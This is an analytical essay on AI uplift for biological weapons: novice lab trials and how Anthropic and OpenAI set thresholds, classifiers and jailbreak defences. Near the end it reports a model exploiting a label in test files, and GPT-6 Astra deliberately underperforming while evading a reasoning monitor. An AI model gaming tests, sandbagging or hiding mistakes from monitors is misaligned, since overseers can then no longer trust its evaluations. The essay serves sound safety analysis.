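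A wrong plan can come from misreading a good answer or asking a bad question, as well as from wrong advice. But Hong and colleagues also found that models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and supplies for this task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates, so models seem to have sped up people's decisions without improving them.

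The SecureBio and RAND counts cover only the AI group. People in the internet group had to make the same choices, and only 18% of them completed the task, so many may have had unworkable plans too. Bad advice is therefore a better explanation for the models' failure to help than for the AI group's slightly lower success rate, which could easily be due to chance.

Better advice on DNA assembly might not have changed the trial's main result much either. Fourteen people in the AI group produced the virus, and ten of them missed the full sequence only because they had not completed the DNA task. If all ten had completed it, 14 people in the group would have finished the full sequence, just above the 13 or so needed for a statistically significant difference. If people with a workable plan succeeded 41% of the time, about four of the ten would have completed the task, for a total of eight finishers,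 which is more than the internet group's five but not significantly so. This estimate leaves out any time that better advice would have freed for other tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in 2025 models. The 2025 models were also much worse at handling badly written prompts. This matters particularly for novices, who may leave out details that an expert writing a benchmark question would include.

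The improvement is good evidence that some of the obstacles of 2025 have gone, but it does not show how many more people would now succeed. In *What Did We Actually Measure?* (2026), the biochemist Batalis warns against a similar inference in a different context, noting that a model's ability to find errors in a published protocol is not direct evidence that it can help someone with a failed experiment. Likewise, a model that gives the right plan removes one cause of failure, but the person still has to carry out the plan.

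### How hard the hands-on part is

Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that such knowledge is a barrier. Biologists learn as apprentices, Olvera writes, by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under their guidance. Written instructions may say to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the material and the equipment. A beginner working alone can ruin a sample without knowing why, and may not learn from the failure.

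Olvera's first example is measuring and moving small volumes of liquid, which students sometimes attempt more than 50 times before they succeed. The 2025 trial tested this skill, and so few participants met the standard at first that Hong and colleagues added an easier one on the second day so that people could move on to other tasks. Olvera was right that people fail repeatedly at first, but about four in five participants met the original standard within eight weeks, without a teacher.

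Growing cells is a harder test of the argument because biologists traditionally learn from a mentor how to keep cells free of contamination and tell whether they are healthy. Yet more than half of each group succeeded. Hong and colleagues concluded that this challenges the assumption that the task would be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge.

The AI group had its largest lead in growing cells, which depends heavily on practical technique, and fell behind in DNA assembly, where many people went wrong before starting the lab work. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions from models for growing cells but had trouble when they needed a model to analyse DNA sequences. These results fit poorly with the view that models fail because they cannot teach manual skill.

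But people may have learned much of the manual skill from video. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. If a free video can show a technique better than a model can describe it, people may learn it without a mentor, but the model adds little because everyone can watch the video.

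SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak replied to the sceptics in October 2026 with *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision, or weeks without it; weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure and recognise common failures; months to years to learn to adapt a procedure to local conditions; and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse would require only basic skills.

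The trial's results broadly fit their estimates. Its sessions totaled 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. Most participants learned the basic techniques in that time, but very few completed the core sequence. Someone with several months might have done much better, but the trial did not test that, and people who have failed for four weeks may not keep improving at the same rate.

Jia and colleagues also note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. These figures show that many people already have basic laboratory skill, so the need for it would not stop one of them who wanted to cause harm. The figures are weaker evidence that people can acquire the skill alone, because most students have teachers and a working laboratory.

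### Judging advice takes expertise too

The two explanations overlap because a specialist might have noticed the models' mistakes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people without enough knowledge of the field cannot tell whether a model's guidance is correct. She adds that even correct guidance does not give them the skill to adapt it to their own laboratory.

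The SecureBio and RAND counts support the first part of this argument. Many people acted on plans that could not have worked, even though they had weeks to try again. The weakness may not last, however, because a novice has fewer errors to catch if the model makes fewer.

Brent and McKelvey go further, arguing that experts can put into words what makes a technical project succeed, and that models can provide this knowledge. They questioned three models from 2024 and judged their guidance accurate. But they wrote the questions and assessed the answers themselves, and a novice would find both difficult. Their evidence therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The 2025 trial shows how often novices failed even with newer models, but it doesn't refute that conclusion, since a determined person could take longer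 than eight weeks.

Tests from 2026 suggest that models still struggle with some of the judgements that experts make. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points in drug discovery and genomics, and asked the agents what to do next. (The test is separate from FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.) The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one.

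The agents' responses to one-sentence hints suggested that they had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it unprompted. A novice, unlike an expert, probably could not supply such a hint. The criteria also reflected one laboratory's decisions, so an agent could lose marks for a reasonable alternative. Choosing the next step in original research is also harder than finding the materials for a standard procedure, so an agent with a low score here could still be much better at helping beginners.

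Routine work also requires judgement, because real results are often unclear. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data from ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI thought that tests based on figures chosen for scientific papers might miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations. A novice who shows a model a blurred image needs it to handle that kind of ambiguity.

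### Equipment and the rest of the process

The work also requires a laboratory, which neither better advice nor more practice provides. The trial supplied one, and Hong and colleagues warn that the results do not show whether participants could set up their own laboratory or combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks assessments of new technology are often weak because they focus on the first stage of development. Turning a biological agent into a weapon takes further stages, each of which requires different skills and creates new ways for the material to fail. A group also has to make equipment and supplies from different sources work together, often in secret. Secrecy makes learning harder because people who might solve a problem together cannot talk freely.

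Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also describes knowledge that belongs to a team rather than any one member. In one Soviet case, the institute that had designed a weapon sent a production plant detailed instructions and samples, but the plant's staff could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the plant took another three years, for a total of five.

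That case is strong evidence that even trained people can fail when they have only documents to work from. It is weaker evidence about a small group today, because the plant was trying to produce a weapon on an industrial scale. Unlike documents, a model can also answer questions and suggest what to change when something fails. But if the original scientists never wrote down a crucial step, or did not know they were doing it, a model trained on text would have to work it out from other evidence.

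Jia and colleagues reply that amateurs use community laboratories and that some have built their own. This shows that simple biological work does not require a university, but not that someone could carry out a long and dangerous project in such a place without other people noticing.

The difficulty of getting equipment limits the absolute danger but does not necessarily reduce a model's relative contribution. Suppose one in 20 people who wanted to try could obtain a suitable laboratory, and 5% of those would succeed at the bench without a model, for an overall success rate of 0.25%. If a model doubled success at the bench, the overall rate would also double, to 0.5%, but the absolute increase would be much smaller than one would infer from the trial alone. If the model also helped people obtain or assemble equipment, the increase would be larger, and the trial could not have detected that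 effect.

Olvera does not think the barrier is permanent. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose, AI-guided laboratory robots could eventually do work that now depends on human skill. Existing automated laboratories need experts to adjust them for each new task, and Olvera argues that no legitimate one would carry out the most dangerous steps. A laboratory can refuse only if it recognises what the customer wants, so this protection could fail however well the robots work.

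The evidence suggests that many novices can overcome their lack of manual skill with time and a laboratory. Expert judgement and the ability to organise a whole project are harder to replace, though better models may reduce the need for expert judgement sooner than the need for organisational skill.

### What each side expects from a repeat trial

Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift. If wrong advice caused much of the problem, an AI group using those models should choose workable plans much more often than the internet group, and more of its members should complete the DNA task.

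Olvera and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley do not give a figure for such a trial, but their arguments imply that better plans would lead to few additional successes. More people would start the lab work with the right materials and then fail at it. If the AI group did much better, sceptics could still argue that equipment and later stages would stop an attack, but it would be harder to argue that the need for hands-on skill prevents models from helping.

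The forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were closer to the sceptics. Their median forecast for the AI group in a 2026 repeat was only 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, according to Parry and colleagues. The forecasters responded before SecureBio and RAND published their analysis, so they did not know how many failures had started with an unworkable plan.

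The two explanations lead to different numbers on the DNA task. Suppose that 60 of 77 people with models again request materials, and that better advice raises the number with a workable plan from 29 to 54. If 41% of those 54 people succeed, the same rate as in 2025, the number of successes will rise from 12 to about 22. If the additional 25 people all lack the necessary skill, the number will stay at 12, and the success rate among people with a workable plan will fall from 41% to 22% even though the models have improved.

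A trial of the same size could still miss the difference. If 22 people in the AI group (29%) succeeded and the internet group's success rate was again 18%, the trial would have at most a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit. Researchers would learn more by recording what people used at each attempt, as Rodriguez and colleagues did from the notebooks, than by counting only those who finished.

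They would also need to separate the model's ability from the user's. Righetti notes in the post for METR that participants may be slow to learn how to use models well, and it can take months for others to build helpful tools around a new model. In 2025, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failed experiment might have given the model more information than a beginner's description. But participants who uploaded more images or used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging more use may not be enough.

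In 2026, Active Site sought humanities graduates, whereas most of the 2025 participants had science training. If the new participants succeed less often, the reason may be their background rather than the models. Comparing the AI group with an internet-only group in the same trial will therefore be more informative than comparing it with the 2025 participants.

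## Anthropic: safeguards switched on without proof of danger

In May 2025, a month before the 153 novices entered the laboratory in Cambridge, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. The company said the model might not need them. Its tests had not shown that Opus 4 could help a beginner build a weapon, but they could no longer rule this out, which was enough under Anthropic's policy to justify the safeguards.

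### What the policy required

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, reserved AI safety level 3 for models that substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe. By 2025 the company had a more specific threshold for CBRN weapons, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). A model would cross it if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, produce or deploy such weapons.

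In October 2024 Anthropic also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require a positive case that each model was far enough below the threshold, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). When it announced the safeguards for Opus 4, the company explained that stronger safeguards were compulsory both for a model that had reached the threshold and for one that it had not yet shown to be well below it.

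The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the level 3 threshold for level 2 safeguards to be sufficient. But it had improved on some tasks that stand in for parts of weapons development, and Anthropic expected a later model to approach the threshold soon. After that launch, the company decided to apply level 3 safeguards to its next, most advanced model even if it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready before they were required, and expected to need practice running them.

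Anthropic therefore made much of the decision before it had results for Opus 4. It called the step precautionary and noted that its policy allowed stricter safeguards than a model was sure to need. That slightly understates the rule, because once the tests had failed to rule out a need for stricter safeguards, releasing Opus 4 under level 2 would have broken the policy as Anthropic explained it.

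### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 showed

Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tasks, and experts who probed it for dangerous behaviour found more that worried them. Some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic tested in the same period, improved less and did not come near the threshold, so it stayed at level 2. Anthropic could therefore distinguish the two models with these tests, but could not determine whether Opus 4 was dangerous.

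Anthropic also ran trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, received much higher scores from biodefence experts and made far fewer critical errors. The company contrasted this with RAND's exercise, which found no significant benefit from 2023 models. Better models probably explain much of the difference, but RAND's teams had seven weeks and one of their models refused many questions, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of better models.

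Ho and Berg criticised this trial's unpublished scoring because its threshold seemed to require a score of 125%. If the highest possible score was 100%, no result could have reached the threshold, however dangerous the model was.

Ho and Berg still concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified", because the tests had left the danger plausible. That reasoning fits a policy that requires safeguards unless there is evidence of safety, since unclear test results don't provide that evidence. The secrecy would have mattered more if Anthropic had used the same trial to declare Opus 4 safe, because nobody outside the company could have checked the claim.

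Anthropic's only laboratory evidence at the time pointed weakly away from danger. In 2024, the company had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet, and saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had suggested. But the tasks, like those in the Los Alamos pilot, were too easy to reveal much benefit, and eight people are too few to show much in any case.

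Anthropic had said it might remove the level 3 safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. That would take the kind of evidence Anthropic had lacked when it decided to add them. The trial with 153 novices was too small to settle the question, and stronger models were out by the time its results appeared. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the safeguards.

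### How the safeguards work

Biosecurity specialists told Anthropic that a model would contribute most by helping with long processes that fail often and need repeated advice. The safeguards therefore aim to stop extended help with such processes rather than withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

Users who want that kind of help would normally need a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to disregard its restrictions. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions and so are more useful to someone who needs hundreds of answers than a jailbreak that unlocks only one.

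The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read each request and each answer as Claude produces it and can block either. Anthropic wrote a rulebook that sorted uses into prohibited, relevant to the threat but possibly legitimate, and clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each category and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

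Anthropic also checks conversations afterwards with slower, more accurate monitors, and pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. When it finds a new jailbreak, it generates many similar examples and retrains the classifiers, a process it expects to take days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the blocks.

A second group of more than 100 measures protects the model's files from theft, because a thief could run the model without any filters. For instance, two people must approve access to the files. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that store the files. If the files totaled 1,000 gigabytes and a thief could copy only ten gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, the theft would take 100 days.

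These measures target criminals and other non-state groups. In the month it first had to meet the standard, Anthropic amended it to exclude sophisticated insiders, whether or not a government had recruited them. The company argued that the threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. The argument is reasonable for biological misuse by beginners, but the timing of the relaxation invites suspicion.

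The filters also had a large gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of all its models. The Next Web described the gap in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that supplied them could not have screened out someone with dangerous intentions. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that Anthropic's reviewers would have used.

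Anthropic later had a Claude model read everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 belonged to deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, although it relies on the model having flagged the right conversations. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but it now considered other gaps more likely. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

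The gap matters because Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release a model of uncertain danger relied on the safeguards. Anthropic had carefully checked whether the filters would withstand clever attacks, but then failed for eleven months to notice that they were off for tens of thousands of people. There was also some evidence that the danger was real, because in September 2026 Anthropic (2026) listed biological misuse among the activity it had disrupted on Claude.

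### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now assesses new models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known weapon with catastrophic potential and deploy it. This threshold is close to the one from 2025 but does not cover radiological and nuclear weapons.

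The "CB-2" threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing such a weapon. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The model would have to let that team complete a project that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The fixed 2023 baseline keeps the comparison from shifting as new models come out.

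That definition dates from 26 May 2026. Until then, according to The Next Web, the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop new weapons. In June, Anthropic released a much stronger model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. Anthropic wrote in the system card, which reports the model's test results, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced groups. It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The August Risk Report also found that Anthropic's models might give such groups significant uplift but did not meet the new definition.

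Under the old wording, Mythos 5 would have come very close to the threshold and may well have crossed it. The new wording has some merit, since almost any good research tool "significantly helps" a trained team, and Anthropic said it wanted to track the real threat more closely. The change also had little effect on what the public could do with the model, because Anthropic widened the range of uses covered by its level 3 safeguards anyway, as it promises to do for a model that crosses CB-2. But if Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 crossed the threshold, it would also have had to identify the most worrying routes to a new weapon and advise policymakers on detecting them.

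Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objects to the change in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He thinks models replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now considers only that one. He also thinks companies should honour a threshold even when they believe a particular case of crossing it should not count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to excuse it. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he thinks companies change them too easily, especially when a release is pending. He still thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far.

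The Risk Report rated the danger from new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon within a decade at 5% to 20%. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Mowshowitz quotes overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which match the calculation for ten such groups.

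Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, and that 1 in 50 would be alarming anyway. The report supports the second point. It puts the expected harm from a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 at hundreds of billions of dollars. A chance of 1 in 50 per decade is only about 0.2% a year, but Anthropic expects a new weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. The expected harm would therefore be about twice as large, so a low probability can still justify costly precautions.

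### How experts judged the model of September 2026

Anthropic released the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in September, sixteen months after Opus 4. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model has CB-1 capabilities and falls short of CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". In the detailed section, Anthropic is more cautious about CB-1. It says that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as passing it.

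Automated tests did little to settle the matter. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which experts scored 22.1% and Anthropic considers any score at or above theirs notable. It also passed the 80% mark on both of Anthropic's long virology tasks, with 81% and 87%. Differences of a few points between leading models mean very little, because a recent change in how Anthropic runs the virology test was enough to reverse the order of two older models. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% under the old method and trailed by 55% to 59% under the new one.

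Anthropic relied more on human judgment to assess CB-2. Specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

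Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and tended to be too optimistic. It presented guesses as figures, and some of its calculations were wrong by a factor of ten or more. It readily corrected its plans when users objected, but users who did not know enough to object carried the errors forward. Anthropic regards these weaknesses as a reason the model cannot replace a scarce expert. This argument applies better to beginners than to the CB-2 team, which would include trained scientists who might catch many of the mistakes.

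A separate exercise tested more directly whether a model could replace expert knowledge, using a beneficial task. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best team of generalists beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

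Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This result is the hardest to reconcile with its verdict on CB-2, because the threshold depends on whether a model can make up for missing specialists. But there were only five teams, nobody attempted the task without a model, and the graders judged untested plans. The specialists also noticed a conflict between parts of the plan that the model had missed, and a flaw of that kind might ruin a real project.

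MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, agreed that Mythos 5.1 had probably not crossed CB-2, but noted that the verdict depended heavily on a few experts' subjective judgements. It urged Anthropic to run larger human trials, develop new tests with third parties and arrange independent risk assessments. Larger trials would help most, since a panel cannot support a precise conclusion when one chemist gives the model 0 and two others find it as useful as a specialist.

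### What the filters cost biologists

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable, whose filters restrict work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters, and Anthropic gives biologists access only after vetting them or their organisation. The company has kept this arrangement for the current pair, and in *Claude Mythos 5.2* it explains that people could misuse such a model to create dangerous weapons.

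The 2025 filters were meant to block a narrow class of information, but those on Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions when the model launched in June 2026, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The system passed each blocked question to a less capable model, and users complained that harmless requests set off the filters, sometimes mid-task. Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

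Because attackers are rare, even an accurate filter blocks far more legitimate questions than dangerous ones. Suppose ten out of a million biology questions come from someone planning an attack, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It will stop nine or ten dangerous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much harm the dangerous answers could do and how much the blocked researchers lose by using a weaker model.

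In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifiers follow. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users should notice the change mainly when asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. The figure does not measure how many of the remaining transfers are mistakes, or whether the looser filters let a larger number of dangerous questions through.

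Virology and toxicology remain restricted. Constantin reports Anthropic's explanation that harmful and beneficial work overlap too much in these fields: making some vaccines requires growing the organism they protect against, and a common blood-pressure drug came from research on snake venom. Anthropic also said its tests had found that the model could give a would-be attacker abilities "they could not find anywhere else". The remaining restrictions therefore most affect scientists like those who wrote and took the Virology Capabilities Test, although those who pass Anthropic's vetting can still use the model for such work.

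### The dropped commitment to pause

The policy behind the May 2025 decision contained a stronger promise, that Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. The safeguards were ready when Opus 4 was, so the company did not have to choose between delaying the model and breaking the promise. Anthropic withdrew the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

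Anthropic's reason was that one developer cannot control the total risk. If a developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the chance to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In explaining the rewrite, it said it had once hoped that the world would clearly see the dangers by the time models became this capable, and that governments would help coordinate safeguards too difficult for one company. Those hopes had only partly come true. It counted the level 3 safeguards among the policy's successes, because the need to comply had pushed the company to develop them.

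For biology, the argument is strongest when a rival's model is equally capable and less well protected, because an attacker could switch to it. It is much weaker when one company's model offers help that people cannot get elsewhere, as Anthropic said Fable 5 did. Delaying such a model would keep the help from everyone until another developer caught up, giving governments and laboratories time to prepare.

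Mowshowitz's objection to the changed threshold applies here too. A promise to stop matters most when a company has strong reasons not to stop, and competition is the main one. A company that drops the promise because its rivals may not stop has kept it only for cases where it would have lost little by stopping. But a pledge that Anthropic no longer expected to keep would have misled anyone who relied on it, so Anthropic is at least being more honest by rewriting the policy.

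Anthropic still says it will delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its serious competitors can make such a case and its own protections fall short of theirs. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances too.

However, both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. A model could cross CB-2 without meeting that definition. The policy would then require Anthropic to apply the wider filters and advise policymakers, but not to hold the model back.

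## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: two other ways to set the line

Anthropic applies stronger safeguards until it can show that a model is well below its threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the danger in similar terms but use different rules to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Since July 2025, OpenAI has treated leading models as past its lower biological threshold without definitive evidence that they could help a beginner cause severe harm. Google DeepMind has a separate warning level, which a model can pass without reaching the threshold.

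### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy it introduced in 2023, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what people could have got from unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

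A model can reach "Critical" in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that US health authorities put in their most serious category. Or, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could complete the whole process of making a regulated or new threat without human intervention, in which case it would be Critical even if it made no person more capable.

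OpenAI must protect a High model's files during development and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. For a Critical model, it must halt further development until it specifies safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. As written, this requirement is stricter than Anthropic's policy for CB-2, which does not by itself require a delay.

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

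### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

In June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced the same day that the company was adding safeguards as its models improved at biology.

A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and carry out multi-step research. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) classified the launch as High and called the decision precautionary, noting that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

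The test results were mixed. On virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. It scored higher than OpenAI's other models at finding errors inserted into published protocols, but below the median expert's 42%. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, it beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but not the 80% that experts would have scored as a group by giving their most common answer to each question.

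SecureBio found the agent roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten World-Class Biology questions chosen to test this, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But it failed the 15 Virology Capabilities Test questions that SecureBio chose because o3 usually got them wrong.

OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but that less experienced people would still need laboratory skill and judgement. They also thought some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The evidence was therefore weakest for novices, the group used to define the High threshold.

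OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together take a model across the threshold.

This argument supports the fixed baseline in OpenAI's policy. It does not explain why OpenAI drew the line at ChatGPT agent rather than at o3, but a company that waited for a more obvious jump in capability might never see one. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran, a consultant to the non-profit NTI's biosecurity programme, praised OpenAI's approach as "thoughtful" and "proactive".

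### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

The classification was still precautionary more than a year later, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) placed the model at High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI based this mainly on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached High.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
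|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI uses the last column because a model that refuses a question may still know the answer. Astra passed three of the four thresholds by this measure, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High. It added that wet-lab uplift studies might eventually change that conclusion.

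The treatment of refusals decided one of the three results. On the tacit-knowledge test, the two scores differ by 16 of the 60 questions. Astra would probably have got some of those wrong, so 90% is an upper bound on its true score. Counting refusals as correct is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a model, but safety training can then push a score over the threshold by making the model refuse more. OpenAI attributed most of the large jumps in its adjusted scores to refusals rather than greater ability.

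The thresholds also represent different standards. Three are meant to match an expert at the 80th percentile, while the tacit-knowledge threshold is 80%, the score experts reach by pooling their answers. If OpenAI had used the 80th-percentile score there too, which its 2025 card gave as 63%, Astra would have narrowly passed without any adjustment. The human samples are also small. The threshold for unpublished protocols comes from 12 experts, so two or three people largely determine it. OpenAI thinks models may have become too capable for both that test and the one on tacit knowledge.

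The virology result is the least ambiguous because Astra scored well above the threshold no matter how refusals are counted. OpenAI used all 322 original questions with the usual all-or-nothing marking. For ChatGPT agent, it had described the test as having 350 questions and a human average of 40% rather than 22.1%, so the scores in the two cards are not comparable.

SecureBio reported a third figure for Astra, 57.8%, which leaves out refused questions. It tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. OpenAI's own numbers imply that Astra refused about 7% of the questions and got about 60% of the rest right, so the gap between 60% and 57.8% probably comes from the version or the settings. Astra also scored 57.7% on the revised virology test. Both scores were the highest SecureBio had seen on those tests, but Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on the pathogen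 test (65.9% against 66.5%) and clearly worse on World-Class Biology (61.6% against 67.6%).

### Ruling out Critical

OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical because the model scored below the threshold on all four tests of biological design that OpenAI used. In these tests, a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, such as how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra scored 0.53 on one test and 0.40 on another, both of which had a threshold of 0.60.

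These lines are much less certain than the ones for High because there are no expert scores to base them on. OpenAI set three of them partly from a survey of 14 outside experts, and called all three difficult to set. It was also replacing two older tests, and in one of them some versions of the model had used a label in the test's files to work out how many answers were correct.

The four tests address the first route to Critical better than the second. An expert who needs design help to create a new threat is unlikely to get enough from a model that is poor at design. But a model might need little design skill to run laboratory equipment and make a known, regulated threat. OpenAI lists laboratory automation among the bottlenecks it intends to monitor, and says it is expanding its tests to cover other routes.

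A low score is also reassuring only if the model tried to answer correctly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

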